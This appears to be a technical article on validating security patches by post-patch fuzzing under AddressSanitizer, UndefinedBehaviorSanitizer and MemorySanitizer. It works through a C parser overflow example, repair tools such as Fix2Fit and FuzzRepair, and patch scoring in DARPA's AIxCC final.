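# Fuzzing patched code under sanitizers: testing security patches beyond the original exploit input

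## How patches are tested: crash inputs, fuzzers and sanitizers

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many generated inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Security researchers use it mostly on programs written in C and C++, where a small mistake in handling memory can give an attacker control of the whole program. Fuzzing can also test a patch. A fuzzer can run the patched program on thousands of further inputs, and any input that still triggers the original flaw shows that the patch is incomplete.

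Language models now write many such repairs, and the usual test of them is weaker. A flaw is usually found through one input that makes the program fail, called the *crash input* (also a proof of concept, PoC, or a proof of vulnerability, PoV). The system that wrote the patch rebuilds the program, runs the crash input again and accepts the patch if nothing goes wrong. Meta built this *replay check* into the patch generator that comes with AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for AI-written repairs. In announcing the benchmark, Meta explains that passing this check is not enough, because a patch can stop the crash but break the program's intended function. A patch can also stop that one crash and leave the flaw in place, which further inputs can expose.

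Whether fuzzing exposes a flaw in a patch depends on the fuzzer, which supplies the inputs, and on the *sanitizer*, a set of checks the compiler inserts so that the program reports errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

### One overflow and four patches

The C function below reads a record that consists of a type byte, a length byte and a name.

```c
int parse(const uint8_t *in, size_t size) {
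    char name[16];
    if (size < 2) return -1;
    uint8_t type = in[0], len = in[1];
    if (len > size - 2) return -1;      /* is the whole name there? */
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        name[i] = in[2 + i];            /* does it fit? nobody checks */
    return store(type, name, len);
}
```

Suppose the reported crash input has type 1, length 40 and forty letters. The loop fills the sixteen bytes of `name` and then overwrites the next twenty-four bytes of memory. Here are four patches somebody might propose. Each goes just before the loop, except for the extra line in the third.

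```c
/* narrow     */  if (type == 1 && len > 16) return -1;
/* correct    */  if (len > 16) return -1;
/* terminator */  if (len > 16) return -1;
                  /* and after the loop: */  name[len] = '\0';
/* refuse all */  return -1;
```

The narrow patch is an easier mistake to make in a real parser than in this small example. Each record type may have its own branch, and a model working from one crash report can easily put the check in the branch named in that report. The terminator patch comes from the good habit of ending text with a zero byte, which C programs expect.

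| Patch | Replay check | Variant replay | Post-patch fuzzing | Functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Terminator | passes | passes | fails | probably passes |
| Refuse all | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Correct | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The replay check takes a single run, and all four patches pass it. It can show that a patch has no effect on the reported failure, but little else. If a sanitizer produced the original report, the patched program must be built with the same sanitizer, or an overflow that is still there may cause no visible trouble.

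*Variant replay* catches narrow patches by testing them on *variants*, which are different inputs that trigger the same flaw, such as a record of type 2 with length 40. The tester fuzzes the vulnerable program once, usually starting from the crash input, keeps the variants found, and runs every candidate patch on all of them. Fuzzing takes the most computation, but it happens before any patch exists, and each further patch needs only a few runs. Patches are also easy to compare because they all face the same inputs. Variants can come from other sources too. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for programs that find and patch flaws without human help, the organisers scored each patch against the crash inputs of all the teams.

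Variant replay can miss bugs that a patch introduces, because every variant is an input that made the *old* program fail. In the example, the variants all have a length above 16, and the terminator patch rejects them. But a name of exactly sixteen letters now makes the program write its zero byte to `name[16]`, one place past the end. That record was harmless before the patch, so no collection of old crash inputs contains it.

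*Post-patch fuzzing* can find it, because the new campaign runs on the patched program itself. It covers the remaining ways to reach the original flaw and any bug the patch introduced. The tester has to run a new campaign for every patch, and since a fuzzer makes random choices, the same patch may pass one campaign and fail the next. The tester also has to sort the results, because fuzzing a large program may trigger an old, unrelated bug. A report counts as a *surviving crash* only if it shows that the original flaw is still reachable. In the example, the overflow in the copying loop under the narrow patch is a surviving crash, while the stray zero byte is a new bug. Either is a reason to send the patch back, but counting reports doesn't distinguish between them.

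Crash inputs, fuzzers and sanitizers don't catch a patch that rejects every input, since a parser that does nothing cannot overflow. Functional tests, which developers use to confirm that valid inputs give the right results, catch it immediately. They catch subtler damage only if someone wrote a test for it. For example, a patch that uses `len >= 16` instead of `len > 16` rejects valid sixteen-letter names, but it passes unless a test includes one. If an accepted fix already exists, *output comparison* can catch more of these errors. The tester runs harmless inputs through the patched program and through a version with that fix, called the *reference patch*, and compares the results.

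Such questions arise even in Meta's own teaching example, in which a program copies text of any length into an eight-byte buffer. The patch removes the overflow by copying only the first seven characters. Whether silently shortening the text is correct depends on what the program is supposed to do with it, and a sanitizer cannot check that.

### How a fuzzer searches

The fuzzers in common use are *coverage-guided*. *Automated Test-Case Generation* (Gurfinkel, 2020), a set of university lecture slides, places them between blind random testing and methods that analyze the program's code: the fuzzer repeatedly tries inputs meant to reach new paths through the program and checks after each run whether they did.

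1. The compiler adds code to the program that records which branches each input takes.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, which starts with a few examples called seeds, and alters it by changing bytes, deleting or repeating a stretch, or joining it to part of another input.
3. It runs the program on the altered input.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to the collection. If the run ended in a failure, it saves the input for the tester. Otherwise it discards the input, and in every case goes back to step 2.

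A small program called a *harness* connects the fuzzer to the code under test. For the parser it is almost nothing:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Suppose the only seed is a type 1 record with the name "abc". If the fuzzer changes the length byte to 40, the program rejects the record because the input has fewer than 40 bytes of name. That run still reaches a new line of code, so the fuzzer keeps the input and continues to mutate it. A later mutation adds enough bytes to pass the length check, and the loop runs past the end of the array. Changing one more byte turns this input into a type 2 variant.

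If a patched program's flaw can still be reached, but only when four bytes of the input equal one particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries, and coverage feedback doesn't show progress until all four bytes are right. Fuzzers get past such obstacles with dictionaries of likely values, better seeds, or outside help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AIxCC final based on the finalists' code and the organisers' records, describes teams that used language models to produce inputs for the places where a fuzzer had got stuck. Every team that tried this had the model write a Python script to generate the input instead of writing the input directly.

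A fuzzer cannot reach code that the harness never calls, however long it runs, so a patch can pass testing and still leave a flaw reachable through code that no harness covers. The AIxCC challenges used projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of harnesses in those projects ranged from one, for the video decoder dav1d, to 55, for the network-traffic library nDPI.

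Sanitizers exist because failures can be hard to notice or diagnose. A one-byte overflow often lands on memory that the program was not using for anything important at that moment, and the program finishes normally. According to Gurfinkel's slides, "do not crash" is an easy test criterion to check, but the crash often comes too late or gives the tester too little information.

### AddressSanitizer: which memory is valid

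AddressSanitizer (ASan) is the sanitizer nearly everybody uses. It finds accesses outside the bounds of an object and accesses to memory the program has already freed. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues describe three mechanisms in *AddressSanitizer*, the 2012 Google paper that introduced the tool.

The central one is *shadow memory*, a record of which bytes the program may touch. Memory allocators hand out blocks that start at multiples of eight, so ASan divides memory into groups of eight bytes and keeps one shadow byte for each group. A shadow byte of 0 means that all eight bytes are valid. A value *k* from 1 to 7 means that only the first *k* are, and a negative value means that none are. Different negative values stand for different kinds of forbidden memory, which is how a report can distinguish an overflow from a use of freed memory. The shadow byte for an address lies at

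shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset

where `>> 3` divides by eight and discards the remainder, and the offset is a constant for each platform. The compiler optimises the program first and then, before the reads and writes that remain, inserts instructions that compute this address, load the shadow byte and test it. An access that the optimiser has removed gets no check. For accesses of fewer than eight bytes the test is slightly longer. It reports an error if the shadow byte *k* is not zero and

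(address & 7) + access size > *k*

where `address & 7` is the position of the access within its group of eight.

If the array `name` starts at address 0x1000, its sixteen bytes fill two groups, whose shadow bytes, at offset + 0x200 and offset + 0x201, are both 0. The write to `name[16]` goes to address 0x1010, whose shadow byte is at offset + 0x202. ASan reports the write only if that byte is negative. Its second mechanism ensures this by surrounding each object with a *redzone*, a strip of forbidden memory. In the 2012 version, stack arrays like `name` got redzones of at least 32 bytes, and heap blocks (memory that the program requests while running) got 128 bytes by default. ASan stops the program at the first bad write, before any damage.

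The third mechanism, the *quarantine*, helps detect accesses to freed memory. When the program frees a block, ASan marks the whole block as forbidden and puts it in a queue, so that the allocator does not reuse it for some time. While the block is in the queue, ASan reports an access to it through an old pointer.

ASan checks whether the address is valid at the moment of each access, but not whether the pointer is meant to access that memory. Its blind spots follow almost directly from this limitation.

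AddressSanitizer catches a loop that runs off the end of an array because the loop must cross the redzone, but it can miss an access that lands beyond the redzone. In an example from Serebryany and colleagues, a write to position 500 of a 100-byte block may land in a neighbouring block, where every byte is valid. AddressSanitizer can also miss an access to freed memory, because its quarantine holds only a fixed amount, 256 megabytes by default in 2012. Once a program frees enough other memory, the old block leaves the quarantine and the allocator can reuse it, so an access through the old pointer looks valid again. *LiteRSan* (2025), a paper on a sanitizer for Rust, calls this protection short-lived.

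In *PTSan*, Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon (2026) tested CVE-2025-57807, a flaw in the image library ImageMagick that let an attacker choose how far past the end of a buffer the program would write. They built a small harness, directed the write into another live object, and repeated the experiment under ASan with only modest adjustment. ASan did not report the write, but their own tool, PTSan, did. PTSan stores an object number in the unused bits of each pointer and checks every access against that object's bounds.

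They also ran both tools on MSET, a sanitizer test suite from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers* (Vintila, Zieris and Horsch, 2024). ASan scored 18 out of 72 on accesses that jump over intervening memory, but the suite also counts a test as detected if the sanitizer prevents it from being set up. ASan detected none of these accesses in the tests that ran as intended. It detected half of the uses of memory after that memory's lifetime had ended. Davis and colleagues are promoting a competing tool, but the 2012 paper acknowledges the same two gaps.

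The jump matters less for patch testing than those scores suggest, at least during fuzzing. A fuzzer that can vary the distance will usually try one that hits a redzone, and one report is enough. A stored variant replayed unchanged always jumps the same distance. That jump landed on forbidden memory in the vulnerable build, but a patch can change the memory layout, so the same jump may land in a live object and go unreported. This is one reason to alter the variants a little instead of only replaying them.

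Overflows inside a single object are worse, because there the fuzzer can try every input and still get no report. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) lists them among the errors that ASan does not detect. Change the parser so that it copies into a structure on the heap:

```c
struct record { char name[16]; int priority; };
```

The structure is one object of 20 bytes, with no redzone between its two fields. If a patch compares the length with the size of the structure (20) instead of the size of the name (16), it rejects lengths of 21 and above, which used to hit the redzone. Lengths 17 to 20 still overwrite `priority` with letters the attacker chooses, and ASan doesn't report them. Replay, variant replay and a month of post-patch fuzzing would all report no errors. ASan has an experimental remedy, an extra compiler option that puts padding between the fields.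 One of LLVM's own test programs, readable on Code Browser, uses this option and checks that ASan reports this kind of overflow.

The errors ASan reports are nearly always real. Serebryany and colleagues state that it has no false positives. The *AddressSanitizer* documentation from LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool, tells users who suspect a false positive to look again, unless the report comes from one optional check on containers such as C++ vectors. A report on a patched program is therefore credible, though it may concern a different bug from the one the patch was meant to fix.

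### UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer: operations that C leaves undefined

The C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, and compilers may assume that they never happen. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) inserts checks for them. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* documentation lists, among many others:

- signed integer overflow, where the result of a calculation does not fit its type;
- array indexing out of bounds, where the compiler knows the size of the array;
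- shifts by a negative or too large number of bits;
- use of a null or misaligned pointer;
- conversion of a floating-point number to a type that cannot hold it.

LLVM's example of the first adds 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest value of an ordinary signed integer.

The indexing check catches some of the overflows that ASan misses. The structure above declares `name` with sixteen elements, so UBSan reports a write to `name[17]` even though the write lands in `priority`, which is valid memory. It does so only because the parser indexes the array directly. If the programmer had copied the name with `memcpy`, there would be no index to check, and neither sanitizer would report the overflow.

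Unlike ASan, UBSan by default prints a message after most errors and lets the program continue. If the original parser with the narrow patch is built with UBSan alone and given a record of type 2 with a seventeen-letter name, it prints an error about the index, writes one byte too many, and quite possibly exits with code zero. A test script that checks only the exit code counts this as a pass, and a fuzzer that saves only inputs that crash the program will not save this one. The option `-fno-sanitize-recover` makes the program exit after the report, and `-fsanitize-trap` makes it execute an instruction that normally terminates it. Anyone who uses UBSan to judge patches has to set one of these options or read the messages.

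The standard group of checks leaves out some errors that matter to parsers. It omits unsigned wraparound, which is legal in C. In the example, `size - 2` is unsigned. If a patch removed the line that rejects inputs shorter than two bytes, a one-byte input would make `size - 2` wrap around to an enormous number, and the length check would accept any length. The subtraction itself would produce no report. The standard group also omits the check for data lost in a conversion, so a length of 296 stored in a single byte becomes 40 without a report. LLVM offers both checks separately and notes that these errors are often unintentional. Programs also do both things on purpose, so a tester who turns the checks on must expect reports about harmless code.

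### MemorySanitizer: values nobody has set

A program that reads memory before writing to it gets whatever bytes were already there. The result may be erratic behaviour or, if the program sends those bytes to somebody, a leak of secrets. ASan does not report such reads because the memory is valid, but MemorySanitizer (MSan) does. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* documentation, MSan mainly reports an error when the program branches on an uninitialised value, uses one as a pointer, passes one to a function or returns one from it, or supplies uninitialised data to certain library calls. Copying such a value is not by itself an error, so MSan tracks the copy and reports its eventual use.

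A patch can easily introduce this kind of error. For example, it might skip the copying loop for names over sixteen bytes but still call `store` with a length of 16. Nothing overflows, but `name` now contains leftover data from earlier function calls, which `store` treats as a name. ASan and UBSan don't report this. MSan does, as soon as `store` branches on one of those bytes.

MSan needs to observe every write. If a library built without MSan fills a buffer, the sanitizer still treats the buffer as uninitialised and reports an error when the program reads it. Mozilla's documentation, hosted on Searchfox, warns of false positives for this reason. LLVM supplies substitutes for more than seventy common C library functions, but all other code has to be rebuilt with MSan, and inline assembly may need to be rewritten in C. LLVM describes full coverage as very difficult to achieve. In patch testing,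 a false report can cause a good patch to be rejected, so a tester should first run MSan on the reference patch, if there is one, or on the unpatched program with ordinary inputs, to identify reports that the patch under test did not cause.

### Slowdowns and separate builds

Sanitizers slow the program down, so the fuzzer can test fewer inputs in the time available. For ASan, Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% on a standard set of benchmark programs, with the quarantine turned off. Later figures are higher. LLVM's documentation gives a typical factor of two, *LiteRSan* gives two to three, and Davis and colleagues measured 117% extra running time and more than three times the memory use on a newer set of benchmarks. For MSan, LLVM's documentation gives a typical factor of three, and a further factor of 1.5 to 2 if reports include where the uninitialised value came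 from. For UBSan, it mentions only a "small runtime cost", without a figure.

UBSan can be combined with either ASan or MSan, but LLVM's compiler can't build a program with both ASan and MSan because each needs its own shadow memory and its own replacement for the allocator. Testing with all three therefore takes at least two builds, commonly one with ASan and UBSan and another with MSan alone. A tester with ten minutes per patch has to split that time between the builds.

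Combining sanitizers in one build also has a drawback. ASan stops the program at the first error, so an old bug early in the run can hide the flaw that the patch was supposed to fix. *CombiSan*, a research sanitizer that combines the three kinds of check, therefore delays its analysis until the end of each run. Fuzzing with it was on average 1.7 times as fast as testing with the two usual builds in turn, and it found 81 new bugs in ten programs that OSS-Fuzz was already testing every day.

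Java needs a different approach because the language checks array bounds itself. An out-of-bounds access raises an ordinary exception, and the serious flaws tend to lie in what a program does with hostile input. Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, has detectors that monitor sensitive operations, such as opening a file, starting another program or rebuilding an object from stored data, and report when the fuzzer's input controls one of them. In the AIxCC final, 23 of the 63 planted flaws were in Java projects.

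### A flaw that one sanitizer reports and another does not

One of the C flaws in that final was a signed integer overflow, which UBSan reports and ASan does not. The organisers had planted it in dav1d, an AV1 video decoder with some 261,000 lines of code and, as Zhang and colleagues record, a single harness. Of the seven finalists, only the system from the security firm Trail of Bits handled it. A clean run means only that the chosen sanitizer reported nothing on the inputs tried. Under ASan, the inputs that trigger the dav1d overflow run clean on the vulnerable program too, so a replay check on that build would have accepted a patch that changed nothing.

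## Fix2Fit: fuzzing as a filter on candidate patches before language models

Researchers were fuzzing patches from *automated program repair* tools before language models could write useful ones. A typical tool took a program and its tests, at least one of which failed, and compared the code that failing and passing tests ran to find suspicious statements. It then applied edits from a fixed list of templates, such as turning `if (C)` into `if (C && P)` for some new condition `P`, and ran the tests on each result. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes all the tests, and *overfitted* if it passes them but is wrong on other inputs.

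Most plausible patches were overfitted. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, report that GenProg, an early tool that evolved patches by random mutation, correctly repaired only one of 69 real defects in a standard benchmark. Most patches from GenProg and similar tools just deleted functionality, and they passed the tests because none covered that functionality.

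Long and Rinard then examined the pools of candidates that two better tools, SPR and Prophet, could produce for the same defects. For 45 of the 69 defects, the pools contained no correct patch, and no pool contained more than four. Plausible patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. The ratio was only tens to one for PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the benchmark. Adding more templates produced pools with correct patches for more defects, but the tools often found fewer correct patches because they encountered more overfitted ones first.

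Security flaws are a harder case because the crash input is often the only failing test. A repair tool with no other way to judge a patch is relying on the replay check.

### Opad: letting a fuzzer write the missing tests

Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, generated more tests with the fuzzer AFL. Their tool, Opad, ran these inputs on the buggy program and each patched version, checking for crashes and for errors reported by Valgrind, a memory checker that works on compiled programs. Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches, or 75%. But a single bug in the image library libtiff accounts for 248 of those rejections, and without it the share falls to 41%.

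Opad rejected a patch only if the patched program did worse than the buggy original on some input. Yang and colleagues chose this rule because large programs contain other bugs, which a correct patch leaves in place. If Opad had also rejected patches for failing on inputs that made the original fail, it would have rejected correct patches for 53% of the bugs.

The rule has a serious gap because it cannot reject the narrow patch from the parser example, which checks the length only in records of type 1. Every input that still overflows the array also did so before the patch. Opad also rejected correct patches for three bugs. In one of them, the buggy version of libtiff stopped early, and the correct patch let it continue until it crashed at an obsolete assertion (a check that aborts the program) that was already in the code.

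### How Fix2Fit splits a pool of patches

*Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019) introduced Fix2Fit, a tool that closes the gap in Opad's rule. Fix2Fit also rejects a patch if the patched program fails on an input that already crashed the buggy one, as long as the earlier crash came from the flaw under repair. To decide whether it did, Fix2Fit compares stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress at the time of a crash.

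They also changed what the fuzzer looks for. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer (also called a *greybox* fuzzer) keeps inputs that reach new code, but two patches to a bounds check may differ by a single number, and the input that distinguishes them may run no new code at all. Their example is a flaw in the video library FFmpeg:

```c
if (remaining_space < width + 3)    /* should be width + 4 */
    return AVERROR_INVALIDDATA;
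```

The code after this check needs `width + 4` bytes, so an image that leaves exactly `width + 3` makes it write one byte too far. With one crash input as the only test, the templates yielded 1,807 plausible patches. Four of them replace the condition as follows:

| Return an error if the space is | Space = width + 2 | Space = width | Space = width + 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `> width + 2` | crashes | not run | not run | discarded |
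| `> width + 1` | error | crashes | not run | discarded |
| `< width + 4` (correct) | error | error | decodes | kept |
| `< width + 5` | error | error | error | kept, but wrong |

Fix2Fit finds such inputs in a loop:

1. It sorts the plausible patches into groups. Two patches belong to the same group if their new expressions take the same values on every input tried so far. Fix2Fit builds all the candidates into one program that evaluates every expression when it reaches the patched line, so one run is enough to regroup the whole pool.
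2. It mutates inputs, starting from the crash input, and checks whether each new input reaches the patched line.
3. If an input does, Fix2Fit splits any group whose members now differ, and discards the groups whose patches crash or trigger a report from AddressSanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer.
4. It keeps inputs that split groups, even if they reached no new code, and makes more mutants from them.

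The number of extra mutants depends on a score called *separability*. If *b*(*t*) is the number of groups that input *t* splits, then

separability(*t*) = *b*(*t*) / (largest *b* of any input generated so far)

Fix2Fit builds on AFLGo, a fuzzer that favours inputs whose runs come close to a chosen line of code. It multiplies the number of mutants AFLGo would make by *M*^*s*, where *M* is a maximum that the user sets and

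*s* = separability(*t*) × (1 − 20^(−time / 4 hours))

At the start, *s* is zero, and the fuzzer searches for different routes to the patched line. After four hours, *s* has risen to 95% of the separability, so the fuzzer spends much more effort on inputs that distinguish patches.

Gao and colleagues argue against rewarding inputs for the number of patches they eliminate, because a crash can depend on one exact value. A division by zero needs a zero, and inputs close to the one that causes it usually don't crash. An input that splits a group of patches is more likely to have neighbours that also split groups. When they tried both scores, rewarding splits did better in five of six projects, by at most five percentage points, and equally well in the sixth.

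### What a day of fuzzing removed

The benchmark had 81 defects from six C projects in OSS-Fuzz, including 29 integer overflows and 20 buffer overflows. Gao and colleagues ran each 24-hour campaign ten times.

| Project | Defects | Plausible patches removed | Groups left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj.4 (map projections) | 10 | 71% | 4.8 |
| FFmpeg (video) | 26 | 61% | 98.9 |
| Libarchive (archives) | 12 | 28% | 74.4 |
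| OpenJPEG (images) | 12 | 56% | 47.3 |
| Libssh (secure connections) | 8 | 51% | 28.3 |
| Libchewing (Chinese text input) | 13 | 95% | 1.3 |

The average across projects is 60%. Most of this came from fuzzing as such: on FFmpeg, plain AFL removed 52% in the same time.

The guidance made more difference to the quality of the surviving patches. Gao and colleagues ran the patches that survived each fuzzer on the inputs from all three. Of the patches that Fix2Fit kept, 96.3% never crashed, compared with 85.4% of those that AFL kept. So about one in seven of the patches that survived a day of ordinary fuzzing with AFL still crashed on an input that another fuzzer had found. The true share may be higher, since all three fuzzers could have missed the same crashes.

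AFL's weaker result is also a reason for caution about variant replay. Gao and colleagues point out that a patch changes the paths inputs take, so inputs chosen to cover the original program may not cover the patched one.

### FuzzRepair: mutating the patches too

Fix2Fit started with a complete pool of patches and could only shrink it. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2023) introduced FuzzRepair, which also uses a fuzzer to create the patches. It alternates between two modified copies of AFL. One mutates patches by replacing operators, variables or constants, and adds the plausible ones to a pool. When the pool reaches a target size, the other mutates inputs until it finds inputs that make pooled patches fail. FuzzRepair removes those patches and adds the inputs to its tests, which keeps the patch fuzzer from producing similar patches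 again.

This requires testing patches very quickly, but recompiling a C program can take seconds or minutes. FuzzRepair avoids recompiling by using a technique from debuggers. Suppose the buggy line is `mid = (lo + hi) / 2`, where the sum can overflow, and the candidate patch is `mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2`.

1. FuzzRepair overwrites the start of the buggy line in the compiled program with a breakpoint instruction.
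2. When the program reaches the breakpoint, control passes to a small interpreter.
3. The interpreter uses the compiler's debugging information to find where `lo`, `hi` and `mid` are stored, evaluates the patched line and stores the result in `mid`.
4. The program continues from the next line at full speed.

FuzzRepair tried 240 patches a second on average. Prophet tried seven patch templates a second, and Darjeeling, a newer version of GenProg, tried six patches a minute. FuzzRepair's technique suits only patches that change one or two statements. It cannot interpret an `if` statement directly, so a separate tool first rewrites the program to compute each condition as an ordinary assignment.

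Given one hour per flaw, FuzzRepair found a plausible patch for 41 of the 43 flaws in the VulnLoc benchmark, and Fix2Fit found one for 33. The two flaws that FuzzRepair didn't patch could not be reproduced. A plausible patch may still be incorrect, so these figures don't measure how many flaws either tool fixed correctly.

### Why a crash was the test, and what it could not judge

A fuzzer can produce thousands of new inputs, but it cannot supply the correct output for any of them. Some earlier tools got expected outputs from a correctly patched program, which a repair tool doesn't have. Checking for crashes doesn't require a specification of the correct output. For example, a video decoder should not write outside its own memory, however it is supposed to handle a damaged file.

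A patch that never crashes can still be wrong, like the FFmpeg condition `< width + 5`, which rejects some valid images. Gao and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such patches without expected outputs, or guarantee that the remaining patches never crash. They estimate that expected outputs for five to ten well-chosen inputs would raise the share of patches removed to 93%. They calculated this figure without actual expected outputs, assuming that when an input separates patches into groups, only one group is correct.

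FuzzRepair's crash test rejected an average of 777 patches per flaw, but it rejected none for seven of the 41 flaws. FuzzRepair therefore added a kind of output comparison that uses the *unpatched* program instead of a reference patch. The patched program should behave the same way as the original on inputs that the original handled without crashing. This comparison rejected another 2,237 patches per flaw. Three bugs in GNU's basic command-line tools account for three quarters of these rejections, and the crash test had rejected no patches for any of the three.

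The comparison can also be wrong, because a correct fix sometimes must change the program's behavior on inputs that never crashed it. Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues accept that no method can eliminate overfitting without a precise specification.

### Few repair tools fuzzed their patches

Fuzzing was still an unusual way to check patches. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 tools for repairing security flaws and lists only three that validated patches by fuzzing: Rupair, CrashRepair and PatchWeave. It counts Fix2Fit's fuzzing as part of patch generation and classes its validation as running existing tests, so a broader count would give at least four. Many of the other tools replayed a known exploit, ran the available tests or analysed the patched code without running it.

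Hu and colleagues also ran several tools on a new benchmark and compared the results with the developers' fixes by hand. VulnFix, the most successful tool on C and C++ programs, produced 24 patches that stopped the exploit and passed any available functional tests. Ten of them were not equivalent to the developer's fix. For a flaw in an audio library, VulnFix found the right condition but made the program exit, while the developer's fix limited the size of a buffer and let the program continue.

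### From thousands of candidates to a few

Language models made it possible to repair flaws that no template covers, but their patches often went through the same checks as earlier ones. *CodeRover-S*, the repair agent in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024), checks candidate patches by running the original exploit input on them. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes the usual validation as compiling the program, trying to reproduce the flaw and running the project's tests, and warns that a patch can pass by removing a critical function. GenProg's patches had passed their tests in a similar way.

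Fix2Fit's method does not transfer easily to patches written by language models. It could test a whole pool of candidates in one fuzzing campaign because each candidate changed a single expression, and Fix2Fit evaluates it only on one-line fixes. A language model typically produces a handful of patches, each of which may rewrite several functions in its own way. These patches share no expression whose values a fuzzer could compare, so the tester has to build and fuzz each patched program separately.

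The fuzzing result also matters more when there is only one patch, because it helps decide whether to accept that patch. When Fix2Fit removed 60% of a pool, it saved a developer work, but the developer still chose among the rest. With a single patch, a missed crash may leave the flaw in the released program, and a crash from an unrelated bug, like the one in libtiff, may lead the tester to reject the only correct patch.

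## The AIxCC final: testing each patch against every team's crash inputs

A tester with only one patch to judge needs crash inputs that the patch's author has not seen. Such inputs were readily available in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge because seven teams were searching the same code for the same flaws.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, opened the scored round on 26 June 2025, and the winner learned the result at the DEF CON security conference that August. The teams had no access to their programs, called *cyber reasoning systems*, during the round. The seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored projects, which contained 63 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers wrote most of these flaws themselves, modelling them on historical ones, so that language models could not have seen the answers in training. In 32 projects, the systems received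 a code change and had to find flaws it had introduced or exposed. In the other 16, they had to search the whole codebase.

In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems worked on simplified compiled programs and attacked rival teams' programs. AIxCC systems worked separately on real open-source code, as Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report. But the organisers used each team's crash inputs to test the other teams' patches.

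### Which inputs a patch had to stop

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch counts as fixing a flaw only if it stops every crash input collected for that flaw, including inputs from all the teams and the organisers. The guide gives an example with four teams, A to D. For the first flaw, teams A and D and the organisers each have one input, and team B has two, so a patch from team A must stop its own input and the other four.

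The organisers tested each patch in stages:

1. They applied it to the original code, without any of the team's other patches, and built the program.
2. They ran the functional tests, which could include private ones written for the competition.
3. After the deadline, they grouped the crash inputs by flaw and ran the patched program on them.
4. After the round, people reviewed the patches.

The third stage is variant replay. Each crash input came with the name of its harness and sanitizer, so the organisers could replay it in the right build, such as one with UBSan for the dav1d overflow. They also ran each input 100 times by default. One planted flaw in systemd, the service manager of most Linux systems, causes a crash only on the second run, so a tester who ran its crash input once would have accepted a patch that did nothing.

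A single tester could hardly afford the search that produced these crash inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that the seven systems spent about $355,000 on computing and language models, including the work of patching flaws. Two systems relied on fuzzing to produce crash inputs, while the other five also had language models study the code and construct inputs for particular flaws. Different methods are more likely to reach a flaw by different routes, so their combined inputs test a narrow patch more thoroughly.

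The 2024 semifinal had no such collection. The organisers scored each patch against a single crash input, which the team had to find itself. This disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. In the final, a team could submit a patch without its own crash input, and the organisers tested the patch on the other teams' inputs. Three systems submitted such patches for flaws in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy.

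The final score table in Kim and colleagues' report lists 70 flaws, seven more than the organisers planted, and the teams' discoveries add up to 203. On average, about three teams found each flaw, so the collection was thinner than the number of teams suggests. The rules also gave teams little reason to submit several variants of one flaw. Only the last variant submitted scored, and inputs lost value over time, so sending a second could reduce a team's score. All seven teams tried to remove duplicates before submitting, but team Lacrosse's system still sent more than 1,200 crash inputs for one flaw and found no other flaws.

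Some flaws had only one crash input. The fourth flaw in DARPA's example has one input from team C and none from the organisers, so the test of a patch from team C is only a replay check. This could happen with flaws that the organisers had not planted. The systems found 25 of those in the final and patched 12.

The rule also depends on sorting the inputs by flaw correctly, because a mistake can make a correct patch fail. DARPA compared the crashes and used the organisers' own patches to decide which inputs belonged to the same flaw, presumably by checking which crashes each patch stopped. The five planted flaws in shadowsocks-libev are separate overflows in one long function, and their crash reports differ only in the line number. Some teams' sorting methods treated them as one flaw. If the organisers had done the same, a correct patch for the first overflow would have failed on the inputs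 for the other four.

### What a narrow patch cost its author

A valid patch earned up to six points and a valid crash input up to two. Both lost value as the deadline approached, according to the time multiplier

τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

so a patch was worth 6τ points, which fell from six at the start to three at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the team's total for the project by an accuracy multiplier

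AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)^4

where *r* is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate.

Suppose the record parser with the sixteen-byte name were one of the projects and had a six-hour limit. After an hour and a half, team A submits a type 1 record with a forty-letter name, which earns 1.75 points. After three hours it submits the narrow patch, which checks the length only in type 1 records. The patch prevents the crash from team A's input and passes the functional tests. But team B has submitted a type 2 record, and the array still overflows when the organisers run it on the patched parser, so the patch earns no points and counts as inaccurate.

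The table compares this result with two better ones. It leaves out the bonus points teams could earn by linking a crash input to the patch that fixed it.

| Team A's patches | Points before multiplier | *r* | AM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch at 3 hours | 1.75 + 4.50 | 1 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Narrow patch at 3 hours | 1.75 + 0 | 1/2 | 0.938 | 1.64 |
| Narrow patch at 3 hours, correct patch at 4.5 hours | 1.75 + 3.75 | 2/3 | 0.988 | 5.43 |

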